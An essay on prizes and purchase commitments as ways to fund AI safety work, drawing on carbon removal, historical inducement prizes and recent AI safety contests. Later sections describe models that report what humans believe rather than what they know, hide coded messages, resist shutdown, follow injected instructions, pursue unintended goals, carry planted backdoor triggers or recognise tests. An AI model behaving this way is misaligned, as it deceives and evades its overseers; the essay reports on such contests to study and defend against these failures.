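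In April 2026 Microsoft employees began telling some suppliers that the company was pausing its purchases. One person familiar with the calls said the employees had given financial reasons, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft staff tell carbon removal projects that deals paused*. Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026) reported that at least three developers heard Microsoft was shelving contracts still under negotiation. Microsoft's chief sustainability officer told ESG Dive that the programme "has not ended", but the company would not say whether it had slowed down. In June it signed a new contract for nearly 37,000 tonnes, about a thousandth of what it had already bought. Servan (2026), in *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*, described the contract as symbolic.

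Signed contracts seem to have held up. An industry executive told S&P Global that deals already at an advanced stage had largely continued to close, though some closed a little late. The next round of projects is at risk. Rink found that more than 70 per cent of suppliers looking for finance needed it within three to six months, and no other group of buyers could quickly replace Microsoft. Purchases by everyone except Microsoft and Frontier had grown by about 151 per cent a year since 2021, but from a very small base.

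Microsoft had never promised to buy a fixed total, so suppliers who counted on further purchases bore the risk that it would stop buying. An AMC should reduce this risk by stating the sum in advance, and having several buyers should reduce it further. But some of the early pledges to Frontier may no longer stand. The pledges it announced in 2022, 2023 and 2026 add up to about $1.94 billion, more than its current total of $1.8 billion, and Meta is not among the buyers now listed on its website.

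A group of buyers also can't keep a market going forever. Frontier will spend its new money mainly on 10 to 15 projects, with contracts of eight to ten years, and will favour places where government policy is likely to pay for removal once those contracts end. Britain, for example, plans to let polluters use removals in its emissions trading system by 2029 and to cover the difference between the market price and the cost. Meissner and colleagues estimate that this could initially cost about $199 million a year for only half a million tonnes annually. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission mobilises first coalition of corporate buyers to invest over €120 million* (2026) announced signed and planned purchases from 13 projects. The €120 million is roughly 1 per cent of the $12 billion that CNA reports companies have committed to removal so far.

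*As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* (Schumer, 2026) reports that the United States has delayed its federal purchase prize. Suppliers therefore still don't know who will buy most of their output in the 2030s. Companies that make AI safety tools would face the same uncertainty if one foundation bought most of their work, unless a law, an insurer or ordinary customers gave AI developers a reason to keep buying after the foundation stopped.

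## What innovation prizes have achieved

Purchase commitments are a recent idea, but sponsors have offered inducement prizes for centuries. Rethink Priorities found that the total value of prizes worth at least $100,000 has grown exponentially since 1970, and that inducement prizes made up 78 per cent of that value by 2007. It also found little quantitative evidence on how prizes affect innovation.

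Famous prizes are a poor guide to how often prizes are won, because people mostly remember the successful ones. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), an admittedly incomplete list, records a winner in seven of its eight entries. By contrast, the main French society for encouraging industry had by 1820 paid out only 41.6 per cent of the prize money it had offered.

### Prizes for farm machinery

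The best statistical evidence comes from English agriculture. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) examines the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements and won 1,986 awards, either cash or medals. The society usually announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward, so Brunt and colleagues could check whether inventors then worked on those kinds.

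Doubling the number of cash prizes for one kind of machine, while keeping their average value the same, increased the number of inventors who entered by about 23 per cent. Raising the average value did not increase the number of entrants. Each additional medal increased it by about 12 per cent.

Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, because some entrants may have shown machines they would have built anyway. From 1856 to 1872 the society awarded prizes on a fixed three-year rotation, regardless of the state of the technology, so it could not make its prizes look more effective by favouring fields where invention was already lively. In those years, an additional medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents for that kind of machine, and with 18 per cent more patents whose owners paid the £50 renewal fee. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1 per cent.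 Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues could not distinguish the effect on patents from zero, so their patent evidence depends on those 17 years.

They also tested whether the prizes had only moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Inventors who entered or patented repeatedly were no more likely to switch when a prize was on offer, although these estimates are imprecise. In the working paper, they concluded that redirection could not explain the increase in patents. In the published article, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they accept that it explains part of the increase. Some inventors may also have delayed their patents until a prize was offered for their kind of machine.

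Patents rose about as much among inventors who never entered the competitions as among those who did. Brunt and colleagues suggest that everyone learned from the prizes which problems mattered. This is plausible, because the society was influential, but such a large rise among people who weren't competing makes it harder to be sure that the prizes were the cause.

The cash cannot have been the main attraction. A typical prize was worth about a third of the price of a single machine, and in 1848 manufacturers agreed that even winning did not cover their costs. Medals were valuable because they helped to sell machines, and buyers had good reason to trust them. The society's engineers measured how much force it took to pull each plough, tried out reapers on working farms, and kept the public away until the judges had finished. By 1878 these trials cost about £2,000 a year, more than ten times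 the average cash awarded at a show, which was less than £150 (about £13,300 in total over the 91 shows with full records). A sponsor who wants an AI safety award to be valued as highly as these medals should expect testing to be a large part of the budget.

### Poor judging and personal connections

The economic historian Zorina Khan is much more critical of prizes. In *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, a study of nineteenth-century American industrial fairs, Khan found that prize winners were typically wealthier than patent holders and had higher-status occupations. The awards were largely unpredictable and unrelated to an invention's commercial success. Judges said they were rewarding ingenuity, but they also gave medals for neatness, low prices and overcoming hardship. In Britain, an elite education doubled an eminent inventor's chance of winning a prize, while scientific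 or technical training made no significant difference.

Prizes can also attract the less valuable inventions. The Royal Society of Arts in London at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions. According to *Prestige and Profit*, which examines several thousand of its prizes, inventors with something valuable to sell usually chose a patent instead. For example, Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, and the society gave its gold medal to someone else for a small improvement on it. An AI developer might likewise forgo a safety prize that required it to publish a technique that gave it a commercial advantage. Large modern prizes usually avoid this problem by letting winners keep their patents, as Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018) note in *A theory of grand innovation prizes*.

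Khan's findings are compatible with those of Brunt and colleagues, because inventors may respond to a prize even if the judges often choose the wrong winner. The agricultural society also accepted patented machines and measured how well they worked, whereas juries at the American fairs had wide discretion and entrants could not appeal. Khan's criticism therefore applies most strongly to prizes that depend on a panel's opinion, such as the awards for alignment research that Delaney considered.

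### Why entrants spend more than they can win

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to launch a reusable crewed spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The X Prize Foundation announced it in 1996, and Scaled Composites, an American aircraft design company, won it in 2004. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) compares it with the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, a NASA contest for rockets that could take off and land vertically. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) uses observation, interviews and surveys to study the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which rewarded cars that could travel the equivalent of 100 miles on a gallon of petrol.

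| Contest | Prize money | Spending by individual teams | Spending by all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize | $10 million | About $30 million by the winner | $60 million to more than $100 million |
| Lunar Lander Challenge | $2 million | About $2.5 million by a team that won $1.15 million | About $20 million |
| Automotive X Prize | $10 million | More than the available prize by three teams | Far more than $10 million |

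Kay gives the figures for the two winning teams. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, gives the totals of $100 million and $20 million, while the X Prize Foundation gave Scientific American the lower total for the Ansari prize. Advocates often call this spending leverage because the sponsor pays for only a fraction of the research, but some of it paid for duplicated work and some would have happened without a prize. In a separate study summarised by Challenge Works, Kay found that the Ansari prize sped up research already under way, whereas the Lunar Lander Challenge started work in a narrow field where nobody was active. The smaller prize may therefore have led to more work per dollar that would not otherwise have happened.

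Entrants also spent money to gain publicity, credibility and a chance at later contracts. Scaled Composites secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic soon after its win, according to Challenge Works. In the automotive contest, 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, mostly with money from their own members, friends and relatives. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that many entrants told Murray's team they wanted publicity or new markets, or thought it would be fun, and that winning was not an important motive.

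This partly supports the people in the AI safety debate who put prestige ahead of money. But Challenge Works argues that a large cash prize creates much of the publicity. Organisers also have to pay for races and other events, a cost that Murray found policymakers often overlook. Entrants need money for expensive research too, and prestige doesn't provide it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, warned Congress in 2004 that risky and costly goals need very large prizes. A family can build an unusual car with its savings, but it probably can't afford the computing needed to study a large AI model.

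### The DARPA driving challenges

The Pentagon's DARPA used prizes to draw people into work on driverless vehicles. In 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a desert course of about 142 miles. The contest drew 104 applications and had 15 finalists, but the best vehicle covered only about seven miles. DARPA kept the money and offered $2 million the following year. It received 195 applications, and five vehicles finished a course of about 132 miles, with Stanford University's team winning. A third contest in 2007 offered a total of $3.5 million for driving among other vehicles in a mock town.

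The contests also brought together people who later helped build the self-driving car industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, later led Google's self-driving car project, which began in 2009 and became Waymo. Chris Urmson, from Carnegie Mellon's team, joined him there. Another entrant, David Hall, developed a laser sensor used by most of the vehicles that finished in 2007. A grant could have paid for any one of these teams, but the contests let engineers compare their methods on the same course and showed companies whom to hire.

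However, DARPA's contests built on earlier work and combined pull funding with other support. Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s. Kay notes that the prizes were only a small part of DARPA's research on driverless vehicles, and that teams could draw on other government-funded resources. For the 2007 contest, DARPA also gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance. The contests are therefore good evidence that a prize can speed up a field with some existing expertise, but weaker evidence that it could do the same for a problem on which nobody knows where to start.

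### A winning system that Netflix did not use

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software. The target was unusually clear. Teams submitted predictions, and a computer scored them against ratings that Netflix had kept secret. More than 40,000 teams registered, and in 2009 a group formed from three competing teams won by combining hundreds of models.

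Netflix never put the complete winning system into use. It explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Its customers had also moved from ordering DVDs to streaming films, which let Netflix learn from what they watched. The contest had measured accuracy, but not how much work the system would take to run or whether predicted ratings would still matter three years later.

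Netflix did benefit from the contest, adopting two methods from the team that won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007. The rules required winners of these yearly prizes to publish their methods, which helped everyone else. The contest therefore partly supports Delaney's suggestion of smaller awards for partial results. It also shows the risk of rewarding a single score. A monitor for dangerous AI behaviour could likewise pass its test and still be too slow or expensive for a developer to use.

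### Payments to agricultural companies

AgResults, a $152 million programme backed by four governments and the Gates Foundation, provides some of the most careful modern evidence. It pays companies for spreading useful farming products, usually in proportion to how much they sell or buy, so it is more like an advance market commitment than a contest with one winner. Its evaluators compared participating farmers with similar farmers who did not take part. *An evaluation framework and empirical evidence on the effect of pay-for-results programs* describes the first four projects.

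In Nigeria, companies earned $18.75 for each tonne of maize they collected from small farmers who had used Aflasafe, a treatment that reduces a mould poison called aflatoxin. Hamed reports that 35 companies took part and collected 213,510 tonnes, which implies payments of about $4 million. *Evaluation Final Report Nigeria Aflasafe Challenge Project* (Narayan, Mainville and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the project raised use of Aflasafe by 56 percentage points and net income from maize by 16 per cent. Each $100 of additional yearly income cost the project $43 to $85. The evaluators chose the comparison farmers only after the project had begun, so some of the estimated gains may reflect which farmers the companies picked.

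The project had much less effect on health. Farmers sold nearly all their treated maize and ate untreated maize, so their consumption of treated maize rose by only 0.02 kilograms a day. The companies earned money by collecting as much treated maize as possible and had little reason to tell farmers that eating it would be safer.

In Kenya, AgResults paid companies for selling storage devices that protect grain from insects. Many farmers adopted the devices, but the project caused fewer of these adoptions than its sales records suggested. The farmers' incomes did not rise measurably, because they were already controlling the insects with pesticide. The project cost $39 for each farmer reached, while a typical device cost about $2.50. Sales continued to grow in the two and a half years after the payments ended, so the long-term cost per farmer may be lower.

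AgResults ended its other two early projects, in Uganda and Zambia, because no company made enough progress. Uganda had no effective way to certify the quality of bean and other legume seeds, so companies selling good seed could not stand out from those selling bad seed. In Zambia, government involvement in the market for ordinary maize discouraged companies from investing in a type rich in vitamin A. The Zambian project also rewarded sales of milled maize, which better-off people in cities usually bought, although poor rural families were more likely to lack vitamin A.

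Across the four projects, management cost about as much as the prizes. The projects also show why a sponsor should measure the benefit it wants as well as the result it pays for. If a foundation paid AI companies for each model they examined with an interpretability tool, the companies might examine thousands of models without making any of them safer.

### Changed rules and unpaid prizes

Sponsors often discover problems with their criteria after a contest has started. The Automotive X Prize began with one class of competitors and one race, but the organisers later split it into two divisions and added two races. Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE* reports that the foundation still named three winners, including Edison2, which received $5 million. Murray considers such mid-contest changes almost inevitable, but thinks organisers must respect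 the teams that have already committed. Challenge Works adds that entrants may leave if the rules change too often or the judging starts to look subjective.

The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. The organisers postponed the deadline several times and added $5.25 million in payments for intermediate steps. In 2018 they closed the contest without awarding the grand prize, because no team could launch in time. Postponing a deadline helps slower teams but is unfair to any team that spent more to meet the original date. It also makes it harder for entrants to tell investors when they might be paid.

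Withholding a prize does not necessarily damage trust. In 1877 the English agricultural society withheld a gold medal for a machine that tied cut corn into sheaves, because none of the entries worked well enough. It kept the competition open and awarded the medal a year later to an improved machine. Brunt and colleagues think such strictness made the society's awards more prestigious.

Trust suffers more when an entrant believes it has met the criteria and the sponsor disagrees. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem around the 1750s, but officials disputed whether he had met the conditions, and he was still waiting for much of the money in 1773. Later inventors had reason to discount prizes for this risk. If a team thinks there's a 30 per cent chance that the sponsor will refuse to pay, a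 $10 million prize is worth no more to it than a fully reliable prize of $7 million. A sponsor of AI safety prizes could reduce the risk by putting the money in escrow and letting an independent committee decide who has met the criteria, as the designers of the vaccine AMC recommended.

### Attracting outsiders and established companies

Prizes seem to attract outsiders when entry is cheap, the rules leave the method open, and experts disagree on the best approach. Challenge Works reports that 18 of the 26 Ansari teams came from outside the usual industry. This was partly deliberate. Kay quotes an organiser as saying they kept the prize small enough that large aerospace companies would not want it. Armadillo Aerospace, one of two winners of the Lunar Lander Challenge, was the project of the video game programmer John Carmack.

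Challenge Works describes a study of 9,661 software contests in which Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found that additional competitors lowered average performance, because each had less chance of winning, but made an outstanding entry more likely. The second effect outweighed the first for problems that combined several fields of knowledge. In a randomised trial by Graff Zivin and Lyons, teams competing for a single $15,000 prize produced ideas that judges rated about 25 per cent more novel than those of teams competing for ten smaller prizes with the same total value. Average quality was about the same.

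Outsiders do not always win. Scaled Composites already designed aircraft, and Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were leading universities in robotics. An open contest may be most useful for finding a few capable teams that a grant-maker would have overlooked.

Established companies are more likely to change their plans when a prize affects their ordinary business. Victorian manufacturers entered the agricultural shows for small sums because farmers noticed who won. In 1855 some manufacturers complained that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition". A frontier developer might likewise compete for a safety award if large customers or insurers treated it as a reason to choose one model over another, even if the cash didn't matter to the developer.

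## What AI safety contests have produced

The Ansari X Prize had a target that anyone could check. *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment*, an early post on LessWrong, asked why AI safety had no such prize. Its author suspected that nobody could yet write equally clear rules for one. Sponsors have run safety contests anyway, usually by choosing a narrow task or letting a panel pick the winners. The table compares five of them with the AI Cyber Challenge, a much larger contest in software security.

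| Contest | Money awarded | Entries | Awards | How the sponsor chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | About $60,000 over four rounds | 40, 37, 12 and 10 | 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners | Organisers' opinion |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $274,000 | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | Organisers' opinion, against published counterexamples |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $55,000 of a possible $250,000 | 99 | 11 | Tests on many models, then reviewers |
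| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | About $66,000 | 118 | 7 prizes, 5 honourable mentions | Panel of judges |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 | Panel of judges |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million | About 40 teams in the semi-final | 7 finalists, 3 final winners | Points for finding and repairing flaws |

No award in the first five contests was larger than $50,000. The contests therefore provide evidence about modest prizes but little about the rewards of hundreds of millions of dollars that advocates propose.

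### Prizes for ideas

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid for the AI Alignment Prize, which accepted work on almost any part of AI alignment. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the first round a success and raised the awards from a planned $5,000 to $15,000. But the number of entries fell in every later round. LessWrong's summary of the prize attributes the decline to the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

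Vladimir Slepnev suggested ending the prize. He thought the early rounds had benefited from novelty, and he had no good ideas for making it grow again. One reader objected that entries would not keep falling, because fewer rivals would give each entrant a better chance of winning. The reader wanted the organisers to continue and cancel only if nobody sent anything worth rewarding. Slepnev answered that prestige would fall along with the number of entries, and that he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

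The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, asked a narrower question. Suppose an AI system watches a diamond through a camera, and a thief steals it and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to report what a person watching the screen would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report what it knows. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

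The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any method that survived every counterexample published so far. A promising method that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000. The published counterexamples gave outsiders a clearer target than the judges' approval alone would have. However, ARC could publish new counterexamples during the contest, and later entries had to survive those too. The designers of the vaccine AMC forbade tightening the requirements in this way, but it did less harm in ARC's contest because an entry took only hours or days.

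No proposal solved the problem. Many entrants suggested rewarding the system for answers that helped a second AI system with some task, since true answers should be more useful than false ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the first system could be useful without being honest by hiding a coded message in its choice of words. ARC also acknowledged in *ELK prize results* that the judges made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

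After the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set two precisely defined mathematical problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Nobody fully solved either. According to *Matrix completion prize results*, ARC paid three entrants $500 each for useful partial work and concluded that it had probably not overlooked a simple answer. The ELK contest cost far more because ARC wanted to teach people to think about the problem as well as find a solution, and it paid for attempts that helped teach them.

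The AI Alignment Awards, which had a similar aim, ran two contests with support from a $75,000 Open Philanthropy grant. One was about systems that remain capable in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. The other was about designing a system that neither resists being shut down nor tries to cause a shutdown. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, but their largest award was $16,000. One judge praised an $11,000 winner's unusually good understanding of the problem but did not find the proposed solution especially promising.

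### Prizes for tests and examples

A claim that a model fails at something is easier to check than a claim that a training method would make it safe. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, because such tasks might reveal harm from the way developers train models. In one winning task, a model had to finish the phrase "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" despite the instruction.

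*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers tested the entries. Each entrant had to supply at least 300 examples and show results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the examples on unreleased models that Anthropic and DeepMind lent them, so that an entrant could not win by exploiting the quirks of one developer's models. They also paid people to check that the answers marked correct were right. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 but none of the five second prizes of $20,000 or the $100,000 grand prize, because no entry demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences.

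The Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised the prize money. FTX collapsed about two weeks after the contest closed, and Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes instead. If the money had been in escrow, the contestants would not have had to depend on a second donor.

Many of the findings soon failed to hold for newer models. McKenzie and colleagues report that Google's PaLM began to improve again at its largest size on seven of the 11 tasks, while *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) counts six. That paper also found that a single worked example in the prompt stopped or reversed the decline on every task. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on several tasks but still did badly on the one with the altered quotation.

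One winning task tested whether a model could ignore an instruction hidden in text that it had only been asked to copy. Models first improved as they grew larger and then got worse. Hiding instructions this way, known as prompt injection, has since become a practical security problem for AI agents, so this result has lasted better than most. But the judges could not have known in 2022 which results would last, so a sponsor could hold back part of each award until someone has repeated the test on the next generation of models.

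SafeBench awarded prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour or abilities, with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easily others could use it, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which also announced the results. Three entries won $50,000 and five won $20,000. One first prize went to Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and another to AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent.

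Developers began to sponsor larger contests in 2025. OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unknown weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The entrant ndurner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest drew more than 600 submissions and that volunteers from frontier laboratories helped to organise and judge it. Amazon used mostly push funding. It chose ten university teams and gave each $250,000 in advance. Some of the teams attacked the AI coding assistants that the others had built, and the best attacking and defending teams then won another $250,000 each.

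In the same year, Palisade Research asked the public for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals that their users had not intended. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions in five weeks and nine awards. It highlights any wording in the winning prompts that nudged the agent toward misbehaving, so readers can judge how much of the misbehavior the entrant provoked. The low success rate suggests that easy entry can leave a sponsor with many unsuccessful submissions to review.

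### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's contest was about 100 times larger than SafeBench. It asked teams to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The contest is the closest large test of whether a prize can redirect AI work toward a public benefit, although the work was not research on whether AI models are safe.

DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each before the semi-final in August 2024. Seven finalists then received $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. In the final, in August 2025, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The initial $7 million was push funding and made up nearly a quarter of the $29.5 million total. The semi-final awards also helped to pay for the next stage of work. Together, these payments answer the objection that only rich teams can afford to compete.

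The organisers planted flaws in real programs. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. It earned fewer points if it was slow, and inaccurate submissions reduced its score. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

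The prize money came to more than $1.6 million for each of those 18 flaws, but DARPA was mainly paying for reusable tools. It required the finalists to open-source their systems and, with its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million to help bring them into use. The teams had built their systems for the contest's cloud environment, so software maintainers needed adapted versions. Trail of Bits, which came second, released one that runs on a laptop. These steps removed the obstacle that kept Netflix from using its winning entry, but the release of the code does not show how many maintainers use it regularly.

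Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 worth of credits for using their models. Together, these credits were worth less than 4 per cent of the prize money. The three developers did not compete for the prizes themselves.

### New work or existing work

The entry rules largely explain why some contests produced new work and others rewarded existing work. The Inverse Scaling Prize required a dataset in a particular format, and the AI Cyber Challenge required a complete system that could compete on DARPA's course. Few people would already have had either. Some of the ideas and code surely existed, but the contests gave people a reason to turn them into something others could test.

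SafeBench accepted benchmarks that researchers might have published anyway. The contest opened in late March 2024, and one of its winners, a benchmark called JailBreakV, appeared in early April. Its creators must have done most of the work before they could have heard of the prize. Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, another winner, says it had released the benchmark and presented it at a leading conference in 2024, before the award in April 2025. The contest may have encouraged some other entries, but not all of the winning benchmarks depended on it.

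The AI Alignment Awards gave $6,000 to three Anthropic researchers for a paper on using language models to write tests of other language models. A fourth author received no money because he had advised the contest. Anthropic published the paper in December 2022, about a month after the contest opened. The paper is useful, but a $6,000 prize almost certainly did not cause a large company to produce it.

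Some sponsors deliberately pay for existing work. In its 2023 contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a forecasting tournament. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. Such an award may be fair recognition, but it is closer to a bonus for past work than an incentive to do new work.

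Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize, made one of the few direct statements that a prize changed what somebody did. Kosoy said that without the prize, the winning essay on a research agenda would probably not exist or would have appeared much later. Kosoy usually disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems, and the prize seemed to suit a less formal essay. The prize therefore affected the form of the work more than its subject. Another person considered writing more in the hope of winning, but didn't.

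ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries to its ELK contest and learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but it had already considered most of the general approaches. A sponsor with its own research team may therefore get fewer new ideas from a contest than it would expect from the number of entries.

### Who entered, and whether they stayed

Safety contests have attracted newcomers when entering took little time. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals, and that eight of those people won a total of $70,000. Holden Karnofsky, who had little technical background in AI, wrote proposals that would have earned $15,000 had he not been on ARC's board. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on them, including the time spent understanding the problem.

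Over the whole contest, ARC paid an average of about $1,390 per proposal. If every proposal had taken as long as Karnofsky's, entrants would have earned $46 to $70 an hour on average, although most earned nothing. That is reasonable pay for a side project, but it would not support a team that needed six months and a large computing budget, so such teams had little reason to enter.

Other winners already worked in the field, including several people from DeepMind's safety team who won ELK prizes. In the discussion of the AI Alignment Prize, one reader could not find a winner who had a full-time occupation outside alignment or lacked the financial support to concentrate on it. Alexander Turner replied that this was wrong in at least one case. Turner had developed a winning idea in five to ten hours a week while taking courses and researching molecular design.

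The same prize may also have driven people away. A former entrant suggested that about 30 newcomers tried the first round and were then discouraged by how polished the winning work was. That figure is the difference in entries between the first and last rounds, so the explanation is a guess. Two readers independently proposed separate awards for beginners, which might have helped.

Some newcomers did stay in the field. Turner went on to work on alignment at Google DeepMind. Sam Marks, a mathematician who won $20,000 in the first ELK round, and Adam Jermyn, an astrophysicist who shared a later ELK prize, both joined Anthropic. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, continued to work on the shutdown problem after winning the largest of the AI Alignment Awards.

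These careers are encouraging, but people who write a good proposal in their spare time may be about to change fields anyway. Turner, for example, had developed the winning idea partly for an application to a centre for AI safety research. To estimate the contests' effect, somebody would have to compare the careers of narrow winners and narrow losers several years later. The organisers have the names and scores but do not seem to have published such a comparison. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the AI Alignment Prize, and readers of the Mowshowitz and Slepnev announcement were still asking for it long afterwards.

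Contests can attract many entrants, so a shortage of contestants is not the main limit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a contest, unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, in which AI systems solve visual puzzles that test general reasoning. The contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. A computer scored the entries, so teams could quickly see their results and try again. OpenAI's search for weaknesses also drew more than 600 people or teams. Tasks with fast, impartial feedback seem to attract many more entrants than open questions about alignment, although the larger prizes and better publicity must also have helped.

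### Effects on frontier developers

The AI Cyber Challenge had the clearest influence on a frontier developer. At the semi-final in 2024, a team led by Georgia Tech found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google researchers who were building Big Sleep, an AI system for finding flaws, said this had inspired them to test it on SQLite, where it then found a more serious flaw. Google had started the project before the semi-final, so the contest did not prompt the research but did change what the researchers tested.

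Developers have also used work from other contests. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a winning task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, and Google researchers wrote a paper about how PaLM performed on the prize's tasks. Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes used Cybench, a SafeBench winner, to evaluate frontier models. However, they started using it before the judges announced the winners, so they did not start because of the award.

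OpenAI's contest could lead more directly to changes in a model, because the company could fix whatever entrants found. According to ndurner, one report described a weakness that also affected o4-mini, another OpenAI model. This made the finding more useful to OpenAI, but it does not show that the company changed its training as a result.

Companies have been less willing to invite outsiders to look for bias in their AI tools. In 2021 Twitter ran a contest to find biases in its own image-cropping software, and the consultancy Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer similar rewards in 2022. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found that no other company had offered such rewards for its own AI tool. Possible reasons include bad publicity and the risk that a company would have to rebuild or withdraw its model. A philanthropist could supply the prize money, but that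 would not remove these risks.

None of these contests gave a frontier developer a financial reason to move its own researchers to safety work. Even the $4 million first prize in the AI Cyber Challenge was trivial for such a company, and most of the other contests targeted individuals or small teams. The lack of a visible change in developers' priorities is therefore not evidence that they would ignore a much larger reward. Still, advocates of billion-dollar prizes cannot cite a safety contest that led a developer to change its priorities.

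## Whether interpretability progress can be tested for payment

The safety contests offered so little money that few people had much reason to hunt for loopholes in the rules. A reward of $1 billion would need far better criteria. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the company's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Researchers can work toward that goal, but a sponsor could not put it in a contract, because nobody has a full list of any model's problems and so nobody can tell whether a tool has found most of them. The goal also doesn't specify how many false alarms a reliable tool may raise.

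### What a payable target needs

A sponsor can get around the missing list by creating the problems itself. It trains some models to misbehave in ways it has chosen, mixes them with ordinary models, and pays for a tool that tells them apart. The sponsor can measure how well a tool works because it knows which models it trained to misbehave. It must keep the test models secret, or contestants will build tools that work only on them. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers there proposed around 30 ways to test lie detectors. They gave some of their highest ratings to contests in which one team plants a secret behaviour and another team looks for it.

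Even a secret test can reward the wrong thing. If the altered models all happen to write longer answers, a tool that only counts words will win. The score should rise only when a tool gets better at what the sponsor wants. This is the hardest condition to meet.

A sponsor also has to choose between paying for a method, a benchmark score or a useful finding. A method is easy to check but may not be useful. For example, judges could confirm that a contestant had sorted a model's internal activity into ten million labelled concepts, even if this helped nobody spot dangerous behaviour. Paying for a benchmark score lets contestants choose their method, but they then need only improve the score. A useful finding, such as a serious flaw that the developer didn't know about, is closest to what the sponsor wants. But the sponsor has no known answer to check it against, so experts must decide whether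 each claim is true, new and important.

Alignment is harder to test than interpretability. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to know whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. ARC doubts that running the system on a huge number of inputs would settle this, because a very intelligent system might recognise that it was being tested. Its 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge therefore sets a much smaller problem. Contestants receive the weights of a small neural network and must predict its average output as accurately as possible within a limit on computing. The score is exact, but the weights are random, so the network has learned nothing. ARC is betting that researchers can later adapt the methods to trained networks, and a sponsor who paid for the score alone would be making the same bet.

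### Jane Street's hidden triggers

The $50,000 contest that Patel and Jane Street ran in 2026 shows how well a test can work when the organisers plant the answer. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of chip time to train hidden triggers into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. Contestants could download the complete weights, question the models online and practise on a much smaller warm-up model.

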